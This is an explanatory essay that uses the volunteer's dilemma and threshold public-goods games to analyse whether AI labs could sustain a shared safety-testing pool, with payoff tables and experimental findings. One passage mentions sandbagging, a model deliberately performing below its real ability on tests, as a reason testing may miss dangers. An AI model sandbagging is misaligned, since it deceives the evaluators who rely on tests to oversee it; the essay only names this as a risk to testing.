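# The volunteer's dilemma and threshold public goods: can AI labs sustain a shared safety testing pool when taking part costs more than it pays?

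## Public goods, free riding and the shared testing pool

The volunteer's dilemma and the threshold public-goods game are two models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both describe a task that benefits everyone in a group but burdens only those who do it. In the volunteer's dilemma, one contributor is enough. When a street loses its electricity, one call to the power company gets it restored for everyone, but each household would rather a neighbour made the call. The threshold game needs several contributors, and if too few come forward, their effort is wasted. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) lists some examples of the volunteer's dilemma and its threshold version: charity work, cleaning shared flats, getting up at night for a crying baby, and animal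 alarm calls, which protect the group but put the caller at greater risk from the predator.

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), seem to face a similar task. They test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, good tests are expensive, and much of what one lab learns would be useful to the rest. The labs could set up a pool in which some or all of them pay for testing and every lab benefits from the results. But each lab would have a reason to let the others pay. Whether a pool can last despite this depends on how many contributors it needs, how much each of them pays, and what people mean when they complain that taking part costs more than it pays.

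### Public goods and free riders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the usual definition of a public good as one that is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. Street lighting is an example, because a resident who pays for a lamp cannot stop the neighbours from walking in its light. If the owner can shut people out of a non-rival good, as a cinema does with a film, economists call it a club good. Changes in law and technology can turn one into the other. Analogue radio was a public good until digital broadcasting allowed stations to shut out listeners who had not paid.

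Free riding means benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it, like the neighbour who enjoys the lamp and pays nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* entry distinguishes two forms of the problem. In the first, a few people produce the good and others benefit without helping, while in the second, everybody holds back and the good is never produced. The second is still a free rider problem, although nobody is free riding because there is no good to benefit from. A testing pool could fail in either way.

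In game theory, a best response is the choice that leaves a player best off, given what the others do. Once a neighbour has phoned the power company, for example, the best response is not to phone. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, such as one household phoning while the rest wait. The experiment in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) had an equilibrium in which both participants contributed. Each had 56 items to sort, and the group reward appeared only if they recycled at least 84 between them. Recycling exactly 84 was an equilibrium because a participant who recycled less would lose the reward for both, and one who recycled more would give up individual earnings for no return. Recycling nothing was also an equilibrium, because neither participant could reach 84 alone.

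A contributor is pivotal if the project would fail without that contribution. David Hume argued in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because both are pivotal, and each sees that backing out would end the whole project. He thought a thousand neighbours could not agree, because each would look for an excuse to leave the expense to the others.

### The two games in one table

Suppose that *n* labs decide, separately and at the same time, whether to contribute to a pool. Each contributor pays a cost *c*. If at least *k* labs contribute, the pool succeeds and every lab receives a benefit *b*, including the labs that paid nothing. When *k* = 1, this is the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). When *k* is larger, it is a threshold public-goods game of the kind that Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed in *Participation and the provision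 of discrete public goods* (1984). They considered the game both with and without a refund for contributors if too few people gave. The game below has no refund.

The table gives one lab's payoff, which depends on how many of the other labs contribute.

| | Fewer than *k* − 1 others contribute | Exactly *k* − 1 others contribute | *k* or more others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab contributes | −*c* | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |
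| The lab does not contribute | 0 | 0 | *b* |
| Gain from contributing | −*c* | *b* − *c* | −*c* |

In the volunteer's dilemma the threshold is one, so the left-hand column disappears, because the number of other labs contributing can't be less than zero. A volunteer therefore always gets *b* − *c*. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, includes a three-player version with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1.5. A volunteer earns 2.5 whatever the other two do, while a player who holds back earns 4 if someone else volunteers and 0 if nobody does. If the threshold is above one, the left-hand column returns, and a lab that contributes may pay *c* and get nothing.

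The bottom row shows that contributing can raise a lab's payoff only in the middle column, where the lab is pivotal, and only if *b* is larger than *c*. If *b* is no larger than *c*, staying out is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, as *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) notes for threshold games in general. Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma has no dominant strategy, because the volunteer's benefit exceeds the cost. A lab in that game would pay for the testing if it were sure that nobody else would, whereas a player in the better-known prisoner's dilemma does best by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do.

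### What labs could pool

A safety evaluation is a structured attempt to find out whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from 13 countries, evaluations and audits can combine benchmarks (standardised tests of a particular ability or tendency), more open-ended testing, and scrutiny of how the developer reached its own conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another method, the uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers give some people access to the model and compare their performance with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet.

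Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways labs could cooperate. They could develop and run standard tests together, report accidents and near misses to one another, exchange methods, or share computing power for safety work. They could also separately hire the same outside auditor to test every lab's models for dangerous capabilities. A jointly funded auditor would need its own staff, and staff and computing power are both rival. For example, an expert who spends a month testing one model cannot spend that month on another.

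Test suites come closer to the textbook public good. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a good benchmark, once it serves as a public standard, is non-rival and non-excludable, and that private producers spend too little on benchmarks because they capture only a fraction of the value. But suites become less useful over time, because questions that the newest models all answer correctly no longer distinguish those models, and questions that leak into training data measure memory as much as ability. Models surpassed human scores on SuperGLUE, a language test, within eighteen months of its release. Scarce experts have to write the hard questions that replace the old ones. In pay data from one platform for such work, professionals doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. A pool of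 tests is therefore a running expense, and probably a growing one, so its members would have to decide repeatedly whether to contribute.

Findings are non-rival, but a lab can keep them secret, so a pool of findings could operate as a club good. The safety that the findings produce is harder to limit to members. If one lab's model causes a disaster, the public may turn against all labs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares this to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, and identifies a classic free-rider problem among the firms that would share the loss of trust. The Singapore document points to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but still cooperate on aviation safety information. Researchers are still studying how well the economics of public goods fits AI safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues,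 2025) examines the question using lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

### Six labs and three test programmes

In a small example, six labs (*n* = 6) would all benefit from a pool that needs three full test programmes (*k* = 3), and each contributor pays for one programme. Setting the benefit to each lab at *b* = 1 fixes the unit of account. The cost *c* of one programme is 0.25, 0.4 or 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what testing costs any real company.

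| | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor's payoff if the pool succeeds | 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Contributor's payoff if the pool fails | −0.25 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Cost of three programmes | 0.75 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Gain to all six labs together after that cost | 5.25 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

A lab that stays out of a successful pool receives 1 whatever the cost of taking part. The six labs as a group are better off with the pool at all three costs. Even at a cost of 1.5, they receive 6 in total and spend 4.5. But each lab receives only a sixth of the total benefit, and it compares its own cost with that sixth.

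The example treats the labs as identical, which real companies are not. It also assumes, optimistically, that three completed programmes are certain to deliver the benefit and that everyone can tell whether a lab has done its share. The International AI Safety Report's glossary lists sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. A test programme that fails to detect sandbagging may be worth very little.

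### Three ways for the reward to fall below the cost

The complaint that taking part costs more than it pays can describe three different situations, and the prospects of a pool differ between them.

The benefit itself may be smaller than the cost, as when *c* = 1.5. Even if two other labs have contributed and the pool needs exactly one more, the third lab gains 1, pays 1.5 and ends up 0.5 worse off. The Stanford entry on public goods has an example with the same proportions, in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100 and it costs 150. Either of them would lose 50 by buying it alone, although each would gain 25 if they split the bill. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (Chen, Tao and Yu, 2021) gives a case with unequal players. A project needs contributions worth 10. Three players hold 2 each and a fourth holds 9, so the project cannot go ahead without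 the fourth. The reward in this model grows with the total contributed, but even if everyone joins, the fourth player gets back only 7.5 for the 9 and so stays out. Promises from the other players do not help here, so someone has to change the cost, the benefit or the penalty for staying out.

Alternatively, the benefit may exceed the cost while the contributor is unlikely to be pivotal. With *c* = 0.4, a lab that turns failure into success comes out 0.6 ahead, but it must decide without knowing what the other five will do. Suppose each of them contributes with a probability of one half, which makes 32 combinations equally likely. In 6 of them, fewer than two other labs contribute and the pool fails anyway. In 16, at least three contribute and the pool succeeds anyway. The lab is pivotal only in the remaining 10, a chance of about 0.31, so contributing brings an expected benefit of 0.31 at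 a cost of 0.4. No other common rate of contribution among the five raises the chance to 0.4, whereas at *c* = 0.25 a chance of 0.31 is enough to justify contributing. If the lab knew that exactly two others had committed themselves, contributing would be worthwhile at either cost, so the size of the cost matters here only because the lab is uncertain about the others.

The complaint may also be that a direct payment for taking part, such as a grant or a fee, does not cover the expense. If a sponsor pays each contributor 0.1 towards a programme that costs 0.25, the lab loses 0.15 on the payment alone. A pivotal lab still gains 0.85 overall because its contribution secures the common benefit, but a lab that is not pivotal ends up 0.15 worse off by contributing. A lab that compared only the payment with the expense would refuse in both cases.

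A sponsor might instead offer a single sum for the contributors to divide. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann studied this arrangement in a model of a large population whose members gradually switch to whichever choice earns more. They kept the sum below the total cost of everyone in a group contributing. Quite small sums were enough to move the population out of the state in which nobody contributes, although at first only a small share volunteered. The six-lab example shows why. If the sponsor offers 0.3 in total and *c* = 0.25, a lone contributor collects the whole 0.3 and makes a profit of 0.05, even though the pool fails. A second contributor would cut each share to 0.15, and both would lose money. Three contributors would get only 0.1 each, but each would still have good reason to stay, since the pool would collapse if any of them left.

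## When one volunteer is enough

Suppose the pool needs only one test programme, so that *k* falls from three to one while the six labs and the benefit of 1 stay the same. As long as *c* is below *b*, each lab would rather contribute than let the pool fail, but all six may wait for another lab to do it.

### How often identical labs volunteer

Diekmann looked for an equilibrium among identical players who cannot consult one another. The labs cannot all volunteer in equilibrium, because any of them could hold back and still get the benefit. They cannot all hold back either, because any of them would gain *b* − *c* by volunteering. In the symmetric equilibrium, each lab therefore volunteers with some probability *p* between 0 and 1. A lab will leave its choice to chance only if volunteering and holding back have the same expected payoff, and this condition determines *p*.

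A lab that volunteers gets *b* − *c* whatever the others do. A lab that holds back gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 other labs hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The two choices have the same expected payoff when

*b*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*.

The left-hand side is the benefit multiplied by the chance of being pivotal. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

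The pool fails if all *n* labs hold back, and the probability of that is

(1 − *p*)^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

At a cost of 0.25, each of two labs volunteers with a probability of 0.75, and the pool succeeds 94% of the time. With six labs, that probability drops to about 0.24 and the pool succeeds 81% of the time. Adding more labs lowers the success rate towards 75%. If the cost rises to 0.4, each of six labs volunteers with a probability of about 0.17, and the pool succeeds 67% of the time.

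A pool with more potential volunteers fails more often. A lab is indifferent between volunteering and holding back only if the chance that all the others hold back equals *c*/*b*, which is 0.25 here however many others there are. The pool fails if that lab holds back too, which it does 25% of the time in a pair and 76% of the time in a group of six. The chance of failure therefore rises from about 6% to 19%.

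The equilibrium is also inefficient. Volunteering and not volunteering have the same expected payoff, so each lab can expect *b* − *c*, or 0.75, which it could guarantee by always volunteering. The six labs' expected total is 4.5, but it would be 5.75 if exactly one volunteered.

Diekmann considered superrationality as a way out. On this view, identical players should expect one another to reason alike, so each should volunteer with the probability that would be best if everyone adopted it. For six labs and a cost of 0.25, that probability is about 0.47. The pool would succeed 98% of the time, and each lab's expected payoff would be 0.86. But this is not an equilibrium, because if five labs volunteered at that rate, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them would volunteer, and the sixth would do better to hold back.

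If the cost is 1.5, more than *b*, no lab volunteers, even though one programme would give the six labs a total benefit of 6 and a net gain of 4.5 as a group.

### Choosing the volunteer

The game also has *n* equilibria in which exactly one lab volunteers, as when one household phones the power company and its neighbours wait. The pool then always succeeds, and nobody pays for a second programme. With six labs and a cost of 0.25, the volunteer gets 0.75 and each of the others gets 1.

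There are six such equilibria, and every lab prefers the five in which another lab volunteers. If the labs are identical and cannot talk, they have no basis for choosing which one volunteers. Diekmann concluded that theory gives rational players a definite answer only if they can communicate freely. Even then, the labs have to agree on who pays, and the volunteer may want something in return, such as help with its costs or a promise that another lab will pay next time.

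Labs could also limit the possible volunteers to a small group instead of choosing one. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, notes that there are also equilibria in which some players never volunteer and the rest do so with some probability. If four of the six labs are known not to volunteer, the other two face the two-lab game and each volunteer with a probability of 0.75. The success rate goes back up to 94%. The two possible volunteers still expect a payoff of 0.75 each, while the other four expect 0.94 each.

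A group with some authority over its members can use a rule instead. In *The multiple-volunteers principle*, Goldlücke and Tröger study rules that involve no payments. All members decide simultaneously whether to volunteer. If the number of volunteers exceeds a set threshold, one of them gets the task. Otherwise it goes to someone who did not volunteer, so holding back is no longer a safe way to avoid the work. Competing labs would first have to agree to be bound by the rule, since someone must be able to assign the task to a lab that has declined it.

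### Unequal and private costs

Real labs differ in what a test programme costs them and in how much they would gain from it. In the equilibrium where labs choose at random whether to volunteer, the lab with the most to gain volunteers least often. Suppose that a programme costs Lab A 0.25 and Lab B 0.4, and that each would gain 1 from it. Lab B is indifferent between volunteering and holding back only if the probability that A holds back equals B's cost of 0.4, so A volunteers with a probability of 0.6. By the same reasoning, B volunteers with a probability of 0.75. Lab A volunteers less often even though its programme is cheaper, because each lab's probability depends on the other's cost. The same happens if the costs are equal and A has the larger benefit.

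People do not seem to behave this way. In experiments by Healy and Pate with groups of two and six, which Kopányi-Peuker reviews, people with higher costs volunteered less often. A difference in costs may also help a group to coordinate, because it makes one member the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of obvious solution a focal point. If everyone knows that one lab already has the staff and equipment for a test, the others may expect that lab to run it.

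The odd prediction also depends on the labs knowing one another's costs, as Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) point out in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*. They use a 1994 model by the sociologist Jeroen Weesie, in which players know their own costs and benefits but only the distribution of everyone else's. Each player volunteers if its ratio of cost to benefit is no higher than the chance that nobody else will volunteer. In equilibrium, the players with ratios below a cutoff volunteer.

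Private costs can also reverse the effect of group size. Suppose each lab's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the benefit is 1. With two labs, each volunteers if its cost is below a cutoff of 0.5, and the pool succeeds 75% of the time. With six labs, the cutoff falls to about 0.25, but the pool succeeds 81% of the time because a larger group is more likely to include a lab with a low cost. With twelve, the success rate is 87%. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, prove more generally that when costs are private, the chance of success may rise or fall as the group grows, but average welfare per member always rises. In very large groups, every member does as well as someone acting alone with the lowest possible cost.

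### Waiting for another lab to act

A lab can wait to see whether another lab acts first, but waiting delays the results. Bliss and Nalebuff modelled this waiting in 1984, as did Weesie in 1993 and 1994. Players with more to gain lose more from delay, so a player whose cost is low relative to its benefit tends to act first. Waiting can therefore produce a suitable volunteer without any discussion, although every lab loses something in the meantime.

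*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) uses a simpler model in which identical players choose again in every period. The equation for each period looks like Diekmann's, except that the benefit is the gain from somebody acting now rather than one period later. In larger groups, each player waits longer and is less likely to act at all. In this model, help also arrives later and is more likely never to come.

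Campos-Mercade tested the model with 80 people in Copenhagen. Some played a victim, who started with 20 points and lost one every second until somebody helped. Each victim had one, two or four bystanders, and the first to help lost 4 points. Bystanders received no money for a rescue, so their only benefit was any satisfaction they took in the victim being better off. In the main part of the experiment, each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping.

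| | One bystander | Two bystanders | Four bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 61% | 18% | 11% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Victims who received help | 75% | 93% | 98% |

As the number of bystanders grew, individuals changed their behavior much as the model predicts, mostly by waiting longer to help rather than refusing. But victims did better with more bystanders, which contradicts the model. The same pattern appeared when participants played against a running clock.

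Other experiments show how harmful waiting can be. In one by Babcock and colleagues, which Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but roughly two thirds of those invested only in the last moments. Otsubo and Rapoport, however, found that people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than the theory predicts.

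### Group size in experiments

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) provides the closest match to the six-lab example in the simultaneous game. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Success was worth 1 to each player, failure was worth 0.2, and volunteering cost 0.2. A lone volunteer thus gained 0.8 at a cost of 0.2, the same ratio as a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.25. People in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted, but contrary to the prediction, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

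The table compares the equilibrium with rates estimated in *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, an online re-analysis of the same data. The estimates come from a statistical model that allows for mistakes, so they are smoother than the raw data. The last column shows how often a group would succeed if each member volunteered independently at the estimated rate.

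| Group size | Volunteering in equilibrium | Success in equilibrium | Estimated volunteering | Success at the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 94% | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 6 | 24% | 81% | 31% | 89% |
| 9 | 16% | 79% | 24% | 91% |
| 12 | 12% | 78% | 20% | 93% |

Healy and Pate also tested a cost equal to a quarter of the benefit. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reports the volunteering rates in that test as 51% in pairs and 26% in groups of six. The rate in pairs was well below the equilibrium volunteering rate of 75%, while the rate in groups of six was close to equilibrium. At the reported rates, at least one person would volunteer about 76% of the time in pairs and about 83% of the time in groups of six.

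Kopányi-Peuker tested larger groups. In her experiment, 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each decided once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everybody in a group with a volunteer received €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At €5, 31% of people volunteered in groups of three, and 20%, 23% and 21% did in the larger sizes. At €8, the rates were 20%, 11%, 23% and 18%. The rate did not keep falling as groups grew, although the equilibrium rate drops below 1% in groups of about 100. Groups of three had a volunteer 67% of the time at €5 and 41% at €8. Every larger group had at least one, but there were only twelve groups of 15 and, at each cost, one group of 39 and one of about 100.

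At the lower cost, about one in five members of a group of 103 paid €5, although one payment would have been enough. The extra payments were wasted, but the group still earned about 90% of the most it could have, because everyone received the benefit.

Even the fall in individual volunteering can disappear outside the laboratory. Hillenbrand and colleagues hired more than 2,000 people on an online job platform to rate user comments, partly to identify hate speech. They then asked for a volunteer to rate another batch, and every member of a team received a €0.90 bonus if at least one person volunteered. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The workers did care about the money, since 68% of those whose bonus depended only on their own work agreed to continue, compared with 27% of those offered no bonus. In a follow-up experiment, some workers were told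 that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among them, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30. When the work had a purpose, the difference between team sizes was smaller and not statistically significant.

According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025), laboratory experiments support the first prediction, that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but usually don't support the second, that larger groups fail more often. The evidence for the first is strongest in groups of up to about a dozen, which is also the likely size of a pool of AI labs. Over that range, the estimated success rates in the table hardly change. A pool of six would probably do no worse than a pool of two, but these results give little reason to expect it to do much better.

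### Not knowing how many others could volunteer

People in most of these experiments knew the size of their group, but a lab may not know how many of its rivals can run a particular test. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, show that if the average group size stays the same, this uncertainty raises the equilibrium rate of volunteering or leaves it unchanged, mainly because a player might turn out to be alone. Suppose a lab sees equal chances that one, three or five labs, including itself, can do the work. It then has at least a one-in-three chance of being pivotal, so at a cost of 0.25 it should always volunteer. But agreeing on a single volunteer is no longer an equilibrium, because the chosen lab may be unable to do the job.

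The researchers tested this with 438 people, a benefit of €10 and a cost of €4 or €5. The average probability of volunteering was 41% when people knew their group had three members. It rose to 53% when the group could have two, three or four members, and to 61% when it could have one, three or five. The difference between the two uncertain conditions was only weakly significant, so not knowing the group size may have mattered more than the amount of uncertainty. People did not volunteer significantly more when the cost was lower.

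### Why larger groups succeed more often than predicted

Goeree and colleagues explain their results by random error. In a quantal response equilibrium, people usually choose the option with the higher expected payoff but sometimes choose the other one, and they take into account that others do the same. Errors move the rate of volunteering towards one half. This lowers the rate in pairs, where it would be 75% without errors, and raises it in groups of six or more, where it would be far below one half. In a large group, a little extra volunteering by each member makes failure rare. But participants differed from one another more than random error would suggest, so the researchers also estimated versions of the model in which people have different tastes for volunteering.

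Campos-Mercade argues that such differences account for most of the effect. About 30% of the bystanders in Copenhagen almost never helped, however many others were present. If 30% of people are like this, the chance that nobody present is willing to help is 30% with one bystander, 9% with two and below 1% with four. These figures are close to the shares of victims who received no help. Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019), in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment on giving money. People gave less often when others could give too, but the recipient ended up better off.

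Some people may want to be the volunteer. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to every member of a group except one, and allowed the others 30 seconds to offer that person help. Helping cost $1 or $4, and only one person had to pay. Some participants offered at the first possible moment, even though someone else might have helped instead. With public recognition for the helper, the share who did this rose from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4. Campos-Mercade doubts that such people explain the Copenhagen results, because none of the bystanders there chose to help immediately every time.

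Guha suggests that some volunteers are guarding against the worst case. A volunteer gets at least *b* − *c*, while someone who holds back may get nothing, so a person who looks only at the worst outcome always volunteers. In Guha's model, if a fifth of people think this way, every group of five or more succeeds. This assumes that each group contains exactly its share of cautious people. If groups were formed at random, about a third of groups of five would contain none.

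People also volunteer more when they expect others to, which none of these explanations accounts for. Hillenbrand and colleagues found this among the online workers, and Hillenbrand and Winter found it in the laboratory. It makes no sense as a way of earning money, since a second volunteer adds nothing to the payoff. The researchers suggest that people follow what they take to be the norm, or do not want to look selfish. But the experimenters did not control the workers' beliefs, so those who intended to volunteer may have assumed that others were like them.

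A second volunteer may be useful if the first can fail. In Ginzburg's model, people search for a fact and share it with their contacts, and more effort makes a search more likely to succeed. Having more contacts makes people more likely to learn facts that usually take little effort to find, but less likely to learn those that take a lot. Safety testing is partly like this, because a complete programme can still miss a dangerous behaviour, so two labs that run the same test may waste less effort than two people who report the same power cut.

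It is uncertain how far this applies to companies, since a firm's decisions have to go through managers and budgets. Even among people, a minority of eager helpers is most useful when one of them is enough, and Bergstrom and colleagues make an exception for tasks that need widespread participation. If 22% of labs were willing to volunteer whatever the others did, a random group of six would contain at least one of them 77% of the time, but at least three only about one time in eight.

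## When several contributors are needed

Suppose the pool again needs three test programmes (*k* = 3). If no other lab contributes, a lab that funds one programme wastes its money, so nobody contributing is now an equilibrium however little a programme costs. Whether a better equilibrium also exists depends on how likely each lab is to be pivotal, meaning that exactly two others contribute.

### The chance of being pivotal

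In the terms of *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004), a lab's contribution is a lost cause if the pool fails anyway, redundant if the pool would have succeeded without it, and pivotal if the pool succeeds only because of it. Only a pivotal contribution gains the lab *b*, so contributing is worthwhile only if *b* multiplied by the chance of being pivotal is at least *c*.

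Palfrey and Rosenthal applied this condition to identical players who choose independently. If each lab contributes with the same probability *p*, somewhere between 0 and 1, the labs are in equilibrium when

C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *b* = *c*.

The first factor, C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1), is the number of different sets of *k* − 1 other labs that could contribute. The second is the probability that all the labs in a particular set contribute, and the third is the probability that none of the remaining *n* − *k* labs does. The product of the three is the probability that a lab is pivotal. When *k* = 1, the first two factors equal one and the equation becomes Diekmann's.

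With six labs, a threshold of three and a benefit of 1, the condition is

10*p*²(1 − *p*)³ = *c*.

A lab is pivotal if exactly two of the other five contribute, and there are ten possible pairs. The chance of this is zero when *p* = 0, because one contribution is too few, and when *p* = 1, because the other five are already enough. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, show that it rises to a single peak at *p* = (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) and then falls. Here the peak is at *p* = 0.4, where the other five labs supply two programmes on average and the chance of being pivotal is 0.3456. A lab that cannot tell what the others will do therefore never expects to gain more than about 0.35 from contributing.

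### The stable rate and the tipping point

At a cost of 0.25, the equation has two solutions, *p* ≈ 0.24 and *p* ≈ 0.58. At the higher rate, the pool succeeds 79% of the time and each lab's expected payoff is 0.65. At the lower rate, these figures fall to 15% and 0.09.

To see which of these could last, Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, use the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Applied to the pool, it makes the rate of contribution change at a speed of

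*p*(1 − *p*) × (chance of being pivotal × *b* − *c*).

The first part, *p*(1 − *p*), makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike. The part in brackets is the expected gain from contributing, and its sign determines whether the contribution rate rises or falls. At a cost of 0.25, the gain is positive between 0.24 and 0.58, so the rate rises towards 0.58. Above 0.58, too many contributions are redundant and the rate falls. Below 0.24, too many contributions are wasted because the threshold isn't reached, and the rate falls to zero. The solution at 0.58 is therefore stable, and the one at 0.24 is a tipping point.

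The dynamic describes a very large population whose members meet in random groups of six, and there are too few AI labs for that. McBride gives another interpretation, in which the same few players each gradually move their probability of contributing towards what would have been their best response in the previous period. The stable contribution rates are the same under both interpretations.

| Cost *c* | Tipping point | Stable rate | Success at the stable rate |
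|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 69% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 59% |
| 0.40 | none | none | none |

As the cost rises, the stable rate and the tipping point move towards each other. They meet at 0.4 when the cost reaches 0.3456, and at any higher cost neither exists. As the cost passes this point, the pool's chance of success drops abruptly from about 46% to zero, because the only symmetric equilibrium left is the one in which nobody contributes.

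A cost of 0.4 is above that limit, even though each lab's benefit is 2.5 times its cost and the group's total benefit is 5 times its total cost (a step return of 5). If one contributor were enough, six labs facing the same cost would still succeed 67% of the time. This is because a lone volunteer is almost certain to be pivotal when few others contribute, so some lab has a reason to act, whereas a lab that needs two partners has less reason to contribute as more of the others withdraw.

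*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* shows that this pattern holds whenever the threshold is more than one contributor but less than the whole group. Contributing is then worse than not contributing when contributors are very rare or very common, and can be better only in between. Among six labs, the critical cost is about 0.41 for a threshold of two or five and 0.35 for three or four.

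If the pool needs all six labs, no contribution is redundant and no lab can free ride. Everyone contributing is then a stable equilibrium at any cost below *b*. At a cost of 0.25, though, a lab should join only if it thinks each of the others will join with a probability of at least 0.76. At a cost of 0.4, this minimum rises to 0.83.

### Agreeing on three labs

These results assume that nothing distinguishes one lab from another. If the labs can agree on who contributes, the critical cost no longer matters. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that whenever the cost is below the benefit, there is an equilibrium in which exactly the efficient number contribute. Suppose Labs A, B and C each run one programme. Each is certain to be pivotal, so at a cost of 0.4 each would lose 0.6 by dropping out. Labs D, E and F would each pay 0.4 and gain nothing by joining, so no lab wants to change its choice.

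An agreement is worth having even when labs would contribute without one. At a cost of 0.25, six labs contributing at the stable rate can expect a combined payoff of about 3.9, because the pool sometimes fails and sometimes collects more programmes than it needs. If exactly three labs contribute, the combined payoff is 5.25.

There are 20 ways to choose three labs out of six, and each lab prefers the ten that leave it out, so agreeing on three volunteers is difficult for the same reason as agreeing on one. Offering first is also riskier, because the lab benefits only if two others keep their word, whereas in the one-programme pool it is sure of the benefit.

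### When the pool is worthwhile but no lab gains by paying

An agreement of this kind cannot hold once *c* exceeds *b*, because even a pivotal lab then loses money by contributing. Yet when *c* is 1.5, the pool is worth 6 to the group and costs 4.5 in total.

A pivotal lab gains by contributing if *c* is less than *b*. The group gains if the total benefit, *nb*, is greater than the total cost, *kc*, which means *c* must be less than (*n*/*k*)*b*. With six labs and three programmes, *n*/*k* is 2, so when the cost is between *b* and 2*b*, the pool is worth having but no lab gains by paying.

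| Cost of one programme | Labs choosing independently | An agreement on three labs | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | A stable rate above 0.4, or nobody | Holds | Worth more than it costs |
| 0.35 to 1 | Nobody contributes | Holds | Worth more than it costs |
| 1 to 2 | Nobody contributes | Each contributor gains by leaving | Worth more than it costs |
| Above 2 | Nobody contributes | Each contributor gains by leaving | Costs more than it is worth |

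The third range widens as more labs benefit from the same three programmes. With twelve labs, it would run from *b* to 4*b*, because the total benefit doubles while the benefit to each lab stays the same.

When the cost of contributing is between 0.35 and 1, the labs need a credible way to settle who contributes. Between 1 and 2, they also need to change the payoffs. At a cost of 1.5 per contributor, the three contributors have a combined net loss of 1.5 and the other three labs gain 3 in total, so a transfer from the non-contributors to the contributors could leave all six better off.

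### How a withdrawal spreads

Suppose the labs contribute at the stable rate of 0.58, and the cost then rises from 0.25 to 0.4, perhaps because new models need longer tests. The chance of being pivotal is still 0.25, so a contributor now expects to lose 0.15, and some labs stop contributing.

The first departures make the remaining contributions more valuable. As the contribution rate falls from 0.58 to 0.4, fewer contributions are redundant, so the chance of being pivotal rises to its peak of 0.35 and the expected loss from contributing shrinks to about 0.05. By then, the rate in the replicator dynamic is falling little more than a third as fast as it did at first. An observer at this stage might conclude that the pool was settling at a lower level.

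But contributing still loses money, so the rate keeps falling. Below 0.4, each departure makes it more likely that the remaining contributions are wasted. The expected loss grows to 0.09 at a rate of 0.3 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.2, so the decline speeds up again. The chance that the pool succeeds falls from 79% at the start to 46% at a rate of 0.4, 26% at 0.3 and 10% at 0.2.

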